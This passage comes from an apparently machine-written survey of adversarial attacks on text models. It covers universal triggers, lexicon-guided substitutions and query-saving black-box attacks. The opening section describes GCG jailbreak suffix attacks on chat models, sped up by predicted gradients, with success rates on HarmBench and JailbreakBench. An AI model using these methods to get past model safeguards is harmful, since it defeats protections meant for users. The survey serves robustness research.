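The predictions are only loosely similar to the exact gradients. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine similarity was between 0.33 and 0.43, and 59% to 65% of the signs agreed, compared with about half for guessing. But predicted gradients sometimes did better than exact ones. On HarmBench, a one-step attack succeeded on 6.1% of requests with the exact gradient and on 20.7% with a predictor fitted to JailbreakBench. This may be partly because Ciosek and colleagues chose the step size to suit the predicted gradients.

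The predictor works only for the model, layer and attack goal it was fitted to, and a new kind of prompt may also require refitting. Fitting took 159 to 260 seconds in the test on Qwen2.5-3B, and the attacker would have to run 1,280 to 2,113 attacks to save that much time. That is far fewer than for DistFlip+, but more than the 320 test requests in HarmBench.

### Predicted gradients for token flips

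Ciosek and colleagues also used predicted gradients to choose real tokens. They started from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack that adds a string of tokens to a request and improves the string one flip at a time. GCG uses HotFlip's first-order estimate to choose candidate flips for each position, then runs the model on a sample of them and makes the flip with the best true loss. The new version predicts the gradient used to choose the candidates and leaves everything else the same.

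| Benchmark and model | Success rate, exact gradient | Success rate, predicted | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| HarmBench, Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| JailbreakBench, Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| JailbreakBench, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.0% | 69.0% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
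| JailbreakBench, Llama-2-7B | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Wherever the attack worked at all, it had about the same success rate as before and produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. The gain is much smaller than 532% because GCG still has to run the model on the candidate flips. The success rate held up because GCG uses those runs to choose a flip by its true loss, so a poor prediction does little harm as long as some good flips get into the candidate sets.

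HotFlip has no such test, so prediction errors would probably affect it more. Ciosek and colleagues also scale the gradient at each token to length 1 before fitting the predictor. This keeps the ranking of replacements at each position, which is enough for GCG, but HotFlip also compares flips at different positions, and for that it needs the gradients' original lengths.

Fitting the predictor for token flips also requires some searching. For HarmBench, Ciosek and colleagues first ran ordinary GCG on 80 requests and saved the text at the start and after each of 25 steps. They then made seven random variants of every saved text, which together with the originals gave 16,640 training examples. An attacker who switches to another model has to repeat this work and needs that model's weights to do it.

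## Universal triggers, from 2019: one search for a whole dataset

A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that the attacker finds once and then adds, unchanged, to any text. A trained attacker such as DistFlip still has to choose new flips for every text. Using a trigger on another text takes no further computation and no access to the model, so anyone with a copy can use it.

The trigger can be more effective than an attack designed for a single text, even though it has to work on many texts at once. In *FlipJev*'s tests, one search per dataset changed the decision on 43% of unseen documents, while a separate search for each document succeeded on 32%.

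### From "the the the" to a trigger

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted HotFlip to search for triggers. Let t be the trigger, $x_1$ to $x_N$ the texts in a dataset and ỹ the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the trigger with the lowest average loss for that label when it stands in front of each text:

$$\arg\min_t\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J(\tilde y, f(t;x_n)).$$

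To choose a flip at position i of the trigger, the attacker averages the gradients at that position over a batch of texts. Calling this average $\bar g_i$ and the current token a, the best replacement by the first-order estimate is

$$\arg\min_v\;(E_v-E_a)\cdot\bar g_i.$$

This is HotFlip's score with the averaged gradient in place of a single text's gradient. The attacker takes the lowest score because the aim is now to lower the loss for the target label.

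In the toy vocabulary, suppose the trigger is the single word "good", the target label is negative, and the batch contains two positive reviews:

| Flip in the trigger | Review 1, gradient (1.2, −0.5) | Review 2, gradient (0.4, 0.9) | Average gradient (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good → fine | −0.58 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| good → dull | −2.31 | −0.45 | −1.38 |

Each score in the last column is the average of the two reviews' scores, so the attacker can average the gradients first and score the vocabulary once, however many texts the batch contains.

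The search starts from a neutral trigger such as "the the the" and repeats these steps:

1. Put the trigger in front of every text in a batch, run a forward and a backward pass, and average the gradients at each trigger position.
2. Use the first-order estimate to list the k best replacements for each position.
3. Starting from the left, run the model on the batch with each of the k replacements, and keep the trigger with the lowest true loss, or the best b triggers in a beam search. Then do the same at the next position.
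4. Take a new batch and start again from step 1, until the trigger stops improving.

For a classifier of film reviews, this search turned "the the the" into "zoning tapping fiennes".

### Where the computation goes

Step 2 takes |V| dot products per position, which Wallace and colleagues found to be less computation than a forward pass for every model they attacked. Step 3 takes much longer. On film reviews, they tested 20 candidates at each of three positions with a beam of 1, so each update ran the model on the whole batch 60 times. If a forward and a backward pass together take as long as three forward passes, testing the candidates takes 20 times as long as computing the gradients.

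The computation for one search is shared across every text the attacker uses the trigger on. A search with ten updates on batches of 100 reviews would use the equivalent of 63,000 forward passes. For 10,000 reviews, that is about six per review, compared with 60 for a greedy HotFlip attack that makes 20 flips in each.

The tests in step 3 are worth the computation. When Wallace and colleagues searched for a five-word trigger with a beam of 1, testing more candidates greatly improved the results. A wider beam gave little or no improvement for classifiers but helped substantially on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset where a model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph. For SQuAD, the trigger contains a false answer, such as "new york" for questions that begin with "where", and the search chooses the words around it.

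The difference probably comes from how much the trigger's words depend on each other. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around the false answer, the average success rate on "why" questions fell from 31.6% to 1.7%. A wider beam is more likely to find words that work together. For a classifier, each word can push the prediction towards the target label more or less on its own.

The starting point mattered little. Searches from different starts ended with similar losses, which suggests that many different triggers work about equally well.

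In Wallace and colleagues' tests, gradient steps with rounding converged more slowly than scoring the flips. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, found a large gap on film reviews when they allowed sentiment words in the triggers. Rounding did worse than even a random search, lowering accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 68.0%, while scoring the flips lowered it to 8.6%.

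Rounding can still find strong triggers. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, which also appeared in 2019, start from random words and go through the texts one at a time. For each text they move the vector of every trigger word along the gradient and round to the word with the highest cosine similarity. They attacked three recurrent classifiers trained on AG's News, where guessing among the four topics would give 25% accuracy:

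| Words added at the start | LSTM | LSTM, averaging its outputs | LSTM reading in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 28.5% |

The single word "abandonware" halved the accuracy of the first classifier, which then labelled most of the triggered stories Science/Technology. Behjati and colleagues suggest that technical words have this effect because they rarely appear in other kinds of news. Five random words lowered accuracy by only 5%, so the choice of words matters. The halving was specific to one classifier and one position, though. The same LSTM kept 88.7% accuracy when the best single word came at the end of a story.

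### Three words in front of a film review

For their main sentiment test, Wallace and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and an LSTM that reads in both directions. They searched for triggers on the development set, which is kept for tuning, and measured accuracy on the test set. They barred sentiment words from the triggers, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little.

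The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger.

Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to a review would not change a reader's mind about the film, so the true label stays the same. But the reader would notice the phrase, and a simple filter could detect it because the three words are very rare in the training data.

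### One word in front of a hypothesis

The results were more extreme on the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues put one word in front of the hypothesis. They searched for this word using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, then tested whether the triggers transferred to a third, DA-ELMo. The table shows one of the strongest triggers for each true label.

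| True label | Trigger | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5% → 0.03% | 89.5% → 0.15% | 90.9% → 0.5% |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.6% → 0.5% | 79.7% → 8.5% | 83.0% → 13.6% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.3% → 73.3% | 84.8% → 70.9% | 85.2% → 60.7% |

With "nobody" in front, DA classified 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions.

Some of these may not be errors. "Nobody" in front of "a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside" is ungrammatical, but a reader could take it as a denial. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the same problem with fact-checking models, where the strongest triggers were often words like "not" and "nowhere", which change a claim's meaning so that the new prediction is correct. It proposes adding a measure of similarity in meaning to the search. Negation can't explain all of the SNLI results,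 however, since "championship" also lowered ESIM's accuracy on entailment to 0.8%.

### Triggers from word counts

A better explanation is how people wrote the dataset. Crowd workers saw a premise and made up a hypothesis for each label, and many took the same shortcuts. An easy way to contradict "A boy in a large pool" is to write "Nobody is in a pool". According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled contradiction. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) had already shown that such habits are enough to classify about two thirds of SNLI correctly.

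Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how strongly a word goes with a label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}.$$

If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of the hypotheses containing a certain word are contradictions, that word's PMI with contradiction is log(0.9 ÷ 0.333), or about 1. A word that is equally common under every label has a PMI of 0 with each label.

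Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI hypotheses by their PMI with each label, and the trigger "nobody" came first for contradiction. Most of the other triggers were also near the top for their target label. They then skipped the gradient search and took triggers directly from the ranking. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of entailment hypotheses lowered DA's accuracy to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8%, respectively. An attacker with the training data could therefore have found nearly as good a trigger by counting words, without running any model.

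These triggers work on newer models too. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, searched for triggers on ESIM and tested them on ELECTRA-small, a transformer from 2020. The triggers lowered accuracy on entailment from 90.2% to 25.8%, while random words lowered it to 71.2%. The fall was smaller than on the older models, but the search had never used ELECTRA.

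Contradictions were again the hardest to change, with accuracy falling only from 91.1% to 83.6%. Verma and Agarwal attribute this to the many telltale words that contradictions already contain, which one added word can't outweigh. It could also be true, as Wallace and colleagues suspect, that models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and a fixed trigger can't repeat the words of every premise.

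Word counts are less useful for finding triggers on other tasks. Wallace and colleagues built SQuAD triggers from the words with the highest PMI near answers to each type of question, and kept the best of 20 random combinations. On "where" questions, the resulting trigger succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 16.9% for the false answer alone and 42.9% for a trigger from the gradient search.

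Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, found a similar gap with a transformer that detects unfair clauses in online terms of service. Eight-token triggers from the gradient search lowered its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80% to as little as 13%. The eight words with the highest PMI for fair clauses lowered it only to about 76%. A version of PMI that favours more frequent words lowered it to about 60%, a serious loss for an attack that needs no access to the model.

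An attacker can also find triggers using the model without any data. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) report in *MINIMAL* that Wallace and colleagues' method needs about 900 example texts for film reviews and 9,000 for SNLI. They generate their own examples instead, starting from "the the … the" and flipping words until the model is confident that the text belongs to a given class. They then run the trigger search on 300 to 400 such texts. On positive film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same as with real data. The method saves data but adds computation, because the attacker has to run a flip search for every artificial text before the trigger search can begin.

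### Triggers that sound natural

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) wanted triggers that a reader would be less likely to notice. They used a text generator that turns a vector of random numbers, called the noise vector, into a short piece of English, and they changed this vector instead of flipping words.

The classifier's gradient passes back through the generator to the noise vector. Choosing words is not differentiable, so the method uses a trick similar to the one in the Gumbel attack. Each step moves the vector to raise the classifier's loss. If the vector moves a distance of more than 10 from its starting point, the method pulls it back, because the generator writes poor English when its input is too unusual. Song and colleagues run 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points. They choose the final trigger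 by combining the classifier's accuracy with a score for how predictable the text is to GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

They compared their three-word triggers with Wallace and colleagues' method and with the best of 256 random word sequences. The table shows the classifier's accuracy:

| Texts | No trigger | Flip search | Natural triggers | Best of 256 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0% | 18.9% | 43.0% | 49.2% |
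| Negative reviews | 82.6% | 9.1% | 20.0% | 32.8% |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 17.4% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8% | 47.2% | 54.6% | 61.5% |

Natural triggers were weaker in every row, especially on film reviews. The last column shows that breaking entailment on SNLI is weak evidence that a search is good, because trying 256 random sequences is enough to do it. Gradients matter much more for film reviews. Longer triggers overcame much of the resistance seen with contradictions. With the five words "mammals tall beings interact near", the flip search lowered accuracy on contradictions to 13.4%.

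The natural trigger for negative reviews was "combined energy efficiency", while the flip search found "vividly riveting soar". When Song and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of triggers, the workers judged the natural trigger more natural 78% of the time. This fell to 61% when the triggers were attached to real texts. When the workers judged texts one at a time, they found 44% of the natural-trigger texts natural, compared with 23% of the flip-search texts and 83% of the unaltered texts.

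Finding a trigger took about 2 minutes for the film-review classifier and 27 minutes for SNLI on one graphics card. Spread over 1,000 reviews, 2 minutes is 0.12 seconds per review. The triggers also transferred to a BERT classifier that the search had not used, lowering its accuracy by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

However, natural wording makes it harder to keep the true label the same. The three-word trigger for entailment was "he was jailed". Unlike "zoning tapping fiennes", which a reader can ignore as noise, this trigger adds a claim to the hypothesis. If the premise contains nothing about anyone going to jail, the hypothesis no longer follows from it, so the model is right to stop predicting entailment.

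## Sentiment lexicons and other word resources as guides to the search, 2017 to 2026

Wallace and colleagues used a sentiment lexicon, a list of positive and negative words, to keep words such as "amazing" out of their triggers. An attacker can also use a lexicon to choose which words in a text to change or what to replace them with. Looking up a word takes almost no computation, so a good lexicon could save many runs of the model.

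### What the lexicons contain

Wallace and colleagues took their list, the opinion lexicon of Minqing Hu and Bing Liu, from Liu's web page, *Opinion Mining, Sentiment Analysis, and Opinion Spam Detection*. It has about 2,000 positive words and 4,800 negative ones. Hu and Liu started with about 30 hand-labelled adjectives, then repeatedly looked up synonyms and antonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one for each meaning. They added a positive word's synonyms to the positive list and its antonyms to the negative list.

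SentiWordNet gives each word in WordNet a positive, a negative and a neutral score, which add up to 1. Chen and Ji (2019), in *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, give the example of "truly", which scores 0.625 positive, 0 negative and 0.375 neutral.

The lexicons do not always agree. Lecture slides from Stanford (2020) show that Hu and Liu's list and SentiWordNet disagree on 1,004 of the 3,994 words they share, or 25%, while Hu and Liu's list and MPQA disagree on only 33 of 5,402. The Stanford NLP group found that more than 5% of sentiment words changed from positive to negative, or the reverse, between 1850 and 2000, and that the sentiment of words varies widely between online communities.

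### Reducing the number of flips

A search can use a lexicon to choose which positions to change, to propose some replacements and to forbid others. The first two uses make the search much smaller. The third shortens it only a little, but helps keep the text's true label the same.

For a film review of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 600,000 possible flips. If three of the tokens are sentiment words and the attacker considers 50 listed words for each, only 150 flips remain. At 1,000 texts a second, running the model on all of them takes 0.15 seconds instead of ten minutes. The attacker can also try every combination of these flips in just over two minutes. Each of the three positions can keep its word or take one of 50 others, which gives 51³ − 1 = 132,650 altered texts.

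HotFlip estimates the effect of all 600,000 flips in about the time of three forward passes. Testing the 150 flips takes about 50 times as long, but it gives the attacker the true loss for each one. In the earlier example of "a superb cast, a clever plot, a happy ending", all three words of praise are likely to be in a lexicon. An attacker who tested every way of replacing them with neutral words would therefore find the best pair, which an attacker relying on the first gradient would miss.

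An attacker with access to the gradient can also combine it with the list. Ranking only the 150 listed flips by their first-order estimates and running the model on the best ten would take about as long as 13 forward passes.

### Opposites change the true label

The listed word that changes a prediction most reliably is often the opposite of the original, such as "bad" for "good", but that swap also changes the true label. The gradient doesn't help avoid such swaps, since it also ranks opposites highly, as it did with "dull" in the toy vocabulary.

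Opposites are useful for generating counterfactuals, which Chen, Xia and Yu (2021) use to train sentiment classifiers in *Reinforced Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Dual Sentiment Classification*. They argue that training on synonyms or on noisy word vectors cannot correct spurious associations, in which a classifier relies on words that happen to occur with a label. For example, if an actor's name appears mostly in positive reviews, training on a negative version of one of those reviews, with the name left in, helps the classifier learn to ignore the name.

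To make adversarial examples, an attacker could use a sentiment lexicon to limit replacements to words with the same sentiment as the original. Ebrahimi and colleagues' flip from "good" to "terrific" would meet this rule, but so would replacing "good" with any of about 2,000 other positive words. Most of those words mean something else, so the attacker would still need another check on meaning.

A universal trigger has no original words to compare with, so Wallace and colleagues and Song and colleagues barred every word on Liu's list. Triggers still worked without those words. Song and colleagues' eight-word natural triggers lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 27.0% on positive reviews and from 82.6% to 8.6% on negative ones. The trigger for positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", which is gloomy but gives no opinion of a film.

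Even with the ban, the flip search in Song and colleagues' tests found the trigger "vividly riveting soar" for negative reviews, which a reader could take as praise. A trigger made of meaningless characters avoids this problem. Wallace and colleagues attacked a classifier that builds its word vectors from characters, and a single four-character string lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

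### Triggers made of sentiment words

In May 2026, Arockiaraj and colleagues posted a study of triggers found without a ban. They used Wallace and colleagues' code and the same film reviews to compare the gradient search with several simpler methods. For the random search, they ran the model with words drawn at random from the vocabulary and kept those that gave the best loss. The percentages are the classifier's accuracy with the trigger in front of each review.

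| Method | Trigger for positive reviews | Accuracy | Trigger for negative reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | – | 91.0% | – | 89.3% |
| Gradient search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 8.6% | vividly thought-provoking captivating | 9.3% |
| Random search | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11.3% | captivates unforgettable sensual | 20.3% |
| Frequent words | bad, much, characters | 38.1% | good, funny, comedy | 44.2% |
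| Chosen by hand | bad bad bad | 37.8% | positive positive | 47.2% |

Arockiaraj and colleagues do not mention an exclusion list, and their triggers show that they did not apply an effective one. The released code may not include one, since *Universal Triggers Sentiment*, a repository based on the same code, lists sentiment filtering among its own additions. Arockiaraj and colleagues describe their results as directly comparable with those of Wallace and colleagues, but the ban makes a large difference. Wallace and colleagues' trigger for positive reviews, "zoning tapping fiennes", left 29.1% accuracy. Wallace and colleagues also measured accuracy on the test set, while Arockiaraj and colleagues used the development set.

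When sentiment words are allowed, the gradient adds little on positive reviews. The random search came within three percentage points of the gradient search, and within two when both used a beam of 1 (14.6% and 13.1%). On negative reviews the gradient search led by 11 points, or by about five with a beam of 1. The random search probably does well because a film-review classifier's vocabulary contains many strong sentiment words, so a random sample will include some of them and running the model will identify the best.

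The gradient seems to matter much more under a ban, since the best of 256 random sequences did far worse than the flip search in Song and colleagues' tests on film reviews. Part of this difference may come from how the random searches worked, because Song and colleagues drew whole sequences, while Arockiaraj and colleagues probably built theirs word by word.

Leaving out the gradient would save little time, because testing the candidates takes most of the computation in a trigger search. The main advantage of doing so is that the attacker no longer needs the model's weights. The attacker still needs to run the model, because the obvious choice, "bad bad bad," was much weaker than the words found by testing.

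Arockiaraj and colleagues then tried to make the triggers more natural. They allowed only certain sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and penalised text to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. The resulting trigger, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", reduced accuracy on positive reviews to about 4%, compared with 9.0% for a random search with the same restrictions. The trigger is grammatical, but a reader who sees it before a favourable review might well conclude that the reviewer disliked the film. Every such change in the classifier's prediction still counts as an error in the accuracy figures.

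They also trained a classifier on triggered reviews, searching for new triggers after each round of training. A hundred rounds took about two hours. Accuracy rose from 3.0% to 48.8% under attack and from 82.5% to 83.9% on ordinary reviews.

### How often attacks change sentiment words

An attacker who changes only the words in a lexicon is assuming that these are the words the classifier relies on. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, provide a way to check this. They analysed 170 altered film reviews by 43 crowd workers, along with altered versions of the same reviews from four automated black-box attacks. The target was RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. They looked up every replaced word and every substitute in a sentiment lexicon:

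| Attack | Replaced words with sentiment | Substitutes with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| SememePSO, a particle swarm search | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| TextFooler | 19.8% | 14.2% |
| Genetic search | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| BAE, which takes substitutes from BERT | 16.5% | 4.3% |

About four in five of the words the crowd workers replaced were not in the lexicon. The share was about the same in successful and unsuccessful attacks, so choosing sentiment words did not noticeably improve the odds of success. The drop in the model's confidence when a word was deleted was a better guide. The workers succeeded somewhat more often when they replaced words that caused a larger drop (a correlation of 0.26).

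A lexicon could still help in choosing positions despite these figures. If only 10% of the words in a review carry sentiment, attacks that pick them 20% of the time are favouring them. Mozes and colleagues also analysed only altered reviews that other crowd workers judged to have kept their sentiment, which would exclude many attacks on sentiment words. But an attacker who wants to keep the true label faces the same restriction, and a search limited to the lexicon would miss most of the words that attacks changed.

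The crowd workers needed an average of 10.9 queries per successful example, compared with about 140,000 for SememePSO. The screen helped them by highlighting each word according to how much deleting it would lower the model's confidence. Calculating this takes about one query per word, and the 10.9 probably does not include those queries. The workers' substitutes were typically about half as common as the words they replaced, while those of the automated attacks were 4 to 12 times rarer.

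Chen and Ji compared lexicon words with attack words more directly. They wanted sentiment classifiers to rely on words that people would recognise as reasons for a prediction, so they removed some words from each training text and trained the classifier to put the remaining text into an extra class for texts without sentiment. In one version they removed words with scores in SentiWordNet, and in the other they removed words that a genetic attack had replaced.

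Chen and Ji say SentiWordNet has high precision but low recall, meaning that most of its words do carry sentiment but many sentiment words are missing. Words from attacks have low precision and take a long time to find. In one of Chen and Ji's examples, "michel piccoli's moving performance is this films reason for being", the lexicon version removed "moving", "performance" and "is". Since "is" expresses no opinion, the lexicon is less precise here than they suggest. The attack had replaced "performance" and "films" but missed "moving", the clearest sentiment word in the sentence.

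Chen and Ji then used a standard explanation method to find the words that most influenced each prediction, and checked whether those words' SentiWordNet scores matched the prediction. For a convolutional classifier on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the explanations were coherent by this measure for 65% of texts with ordinary training, 70% after removing lexicon words and 68% after removing attack words. The order was the same on two other sets of film reviews. The measure is biased towards the lexicon version, because SentiWordNet supplied both the training signal and the scores. Seven graduate students rated 92% of the lexicon version's explanations as coherent, compared with 85% for ordinary training, but they did not rate the attack version.

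A sentiment lexicon lists words that should affect a sentiment classifier, while an attack finds words that affect a particular classifier, whether or not they should. To build an adversarial example, the attacker needs words that affect the classifier more than they affect a reader, and a general lexicon does not show which words those are.

### Genre keywords and WordNet relations

Using words whose sentiment depends on the subject is one way to get closer to that difference. Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, point out that "hilarious" is praise for a comedy but criticism of a horror film. A classifier that ignores genre may treat it as praise everywhere. For each genre, they collected words that usually express one sentiment in that genre but the opposite across all reviews. Adding such a word should push the classifier toward the word's overall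 sentiment, even though a reader who knows the genre would take it the opposite way.

Their attack ranks the words of a review by gradient, which avoids running the model once for each deleted word. It then goes down the ranking, removing influential adverbs and replacing other words with a synonym, a typo that is also a real word, or a genre keyword of the same part of speech. Sometimes it inserts an adverb before an adjective instead. It stops when the prediction changes.

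Genre keywords more than doubled the share of IMDB reviews that the attack could change, from 42.8% to 90.6%. The classifier's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 32.6% with the keywords and to 57.3% without them. The attack probably also corrected some predictions that had been wrong, which would explain why accuracy did not fall further. With the keywords, the altered texts were less similar to the originals, scoring 0.92 instead of 0.97 on a measure based on word vectors. In a review of a vampire film, "a real winner" became "a real whiner", which a reader is unlikely to read as praise. Samanta and Mehta do not report the number of model calls.

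Replacing keywords doesn't work well without the model to guide the choice. *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (2021) describes an attack on a classifier that sorts texts into genres such as news, fiction and legal writing. The attack replaced the words most distinctive of a text's genre with those of another genre chosen at random. Even replacing all of these keywords changed few predictions.

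WordNet offers a more general source of replacements. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *LexicalAT*, trained a network to choose one of five actions for each word: leave it alone, or replace it with a synonym, a broader term, a narrower term or a "neighbour" that shares the same broader term. For instance, "hamburger" could become "sandwich", and "elephant" could become "donkey". A 20-token text then has at most 80 single flips instead of 600,000. (SemAttack, a later attack on transformers, also takes some of its candidates from WordNet.)

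The network's reward is the fall in the log probability the classifier gives the true label. Because a choice between actions has no useful gradient, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward actions more likely. They trained the classifier on the altered texts at the same time. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a recurrent classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews rose from 80.6% to 81.6%, and BERT's from 92.6% to 93.0%. Random synonym replacement had not helped a similar recurrent classifier in earlier work, so the learned choice of words seems to matter more than WordNet itself. The gains are small, and they don't measure how many model calls an attacker would save.

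Some of the actions can easily change the label, so Xu and colleagues suggest dropping a relation if it is likely to do so in a particular dataset. In their illustration, "one of the biggest disappointments of the year" becomes "one of the biggest boredom of the period", which is still negative but no longer good English.

### Word vectors that separate opposites

An attacker can build the dictionary into the word vectors instead of checking each replacement against it. Counter-fitting uses a resource such as WordNet to adjust existing vectors so that synonyms move closer together and antonyms move apart. After this, "cheap" and "pricey" should no longer be neighbours.

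The trained review generator in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* uses such vectors. Two annotators judged whether the altered reviews had kept their original sentiment. Only 12% of the reviews from an early version of the generator had. Training the generator to aim for a less confident wrong prediction, such as 60% positive instead of 100%, raised the share to 46%. Adding counter-fitted vectors then raised it to 64%, and also making the generator copy all but the most influential words from the original raised it to 68%.

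The sample was small, but the improvement from 46% to 64% suggests that lexical knowledge helps to keep the true label. The generator was ten times faster than HotFlip because it was trained in advance, not because it used counter-fitted vectors, which an attacker could also use with a slow search.

### Fewer model calls with parts of speech and past attacks

Savings in model calls are easier to measure for black-box attacks, which often begin by deleting each word in turn to find the important ones. *FastWordBug* (Goodman, Lv and Wang, 2020) replaces most of this step with part-of-speech tags. It first deletes each word in turn from 200 sample texts and records the part of speech of the most important word in each text. It then gives a high weight to the parts of speech it recorded often.

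To attack a new text, FastWordBug runs the model once on each sentence to find the most important sentences. Within those, it picks words by the weight of their part of speech, without running the model. It then tries four random typos on each chosen word and keeps the most damaging one. Goodman and colleagues compared it with two attacks that measure the importance of individual words, and gave all three the same limit on changed words. The table shows the average number of model calls per text.

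| Texts and classifier | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | FastWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 608 | 552 | 232 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 571 | 570 | 273 |
| AG's News, convolutional | 93 | 70 | 62 |
| AG's News, LSTM | 91 | 71 | 57 |

FastWordBug also lowered accuracy the most in all four tests. On IMDB it needed less than half as many calls as the other attacks, but on AG's News it needed only 12% to 20% fewer than TextBugger. The news stories are much shorter, so there are fewer words to rank and fewer calls to save.

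The call counts appear to leave out the preparation. Deleting each word in turn from 200 reviews of nearly 200 words takes almost 40,000 calls. The attacker saves about 300 calls per review, so it takes roughly 130 reviews to make up for the preparation. Goodman and colleagues attacked 200. The attacker would recover those calls sooner if the same weights worked for other classifiers.

The FastWordBug examples also show why a sentiment lexicon misses useful words. To change a review's classification from negative to positive, the attack misspelled "not", "but", "nor" and "bad". Only "bad" expresses an opinion. The other words negate or contrast opinions, and a classifier that fails to recognise "not" can easily misread the rest of a sentence.

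Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, build their guide from past queries, including the failed ones that an ordinary search discards. They train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each word a weight, to predict which queries succeeded. The next attack tries words with high weights first, so it does not need to rank the words of a new text by deleting each one.

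The attack also narrows the choice of substitutes. When a replacement lowers the classifier's confidence, the attack records the direction from the old word's vector to the new one. For the next word, it finds the 100 nearest neighbours but tests only the 30 that lie closest to the direction that has worked best so far. This resembles following a gradient, but the direction comes from queries, so the attack does not need access to the model's weights.

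Li and Yang applied both ideas to a greedy attack and a genetic one, using BERT classifiers and 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives the average number of queries per text.

| Texts | Greedy | Greedy, with past queries | Genetic | Genetic, with past queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1,134 | 404 | 6,493 | 212 |
| Yelp | 827 | 471 | 6,137 | 187 |
| AG's News | 357 | 188 | 3,495 | 177 |

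The greedy attack remained at least as effective with about 36% to 57% of the queries. On IMDB, learning which words to change was enough by itself to reduce the average to 430 queries, while narrowing the substitutes reduced it only to 829. Since the reviews average 215 words, skipping the deletion step accounts for at most about a third of the 704 queries saved by the learned ranking. Most of the remaining savings probably came from reaching effective words sooner.

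The roughly thirtyfold saving for the genetic attack is less certain because Li and Yang took the original figures from another paper and ran their own version with different settings. Their version reduced accuracy on IMDB to 13.6%, compared with 45.7% for the original, but changed 7.6% of the words instead of 4.9%.

Fewer queries make an attack cheaper and harder to notice. Li and Yang estimate that 1,000 queries to a commercial text classifier cost between $0.50 and $1, so even the original greedy attack would cost about a dollar per review. Using fewer queries would matter more to an attacker who has many reviews to alter, or who faces a service that blocks users for sending too many similar texts.

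### Synonyms with the wrong meaning

All of these savings depend on the replacements being valid. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked the words that several widely used attacks choose from. They first examined PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet and succeeded against a BERT classifier on 57% of AG's News stories.

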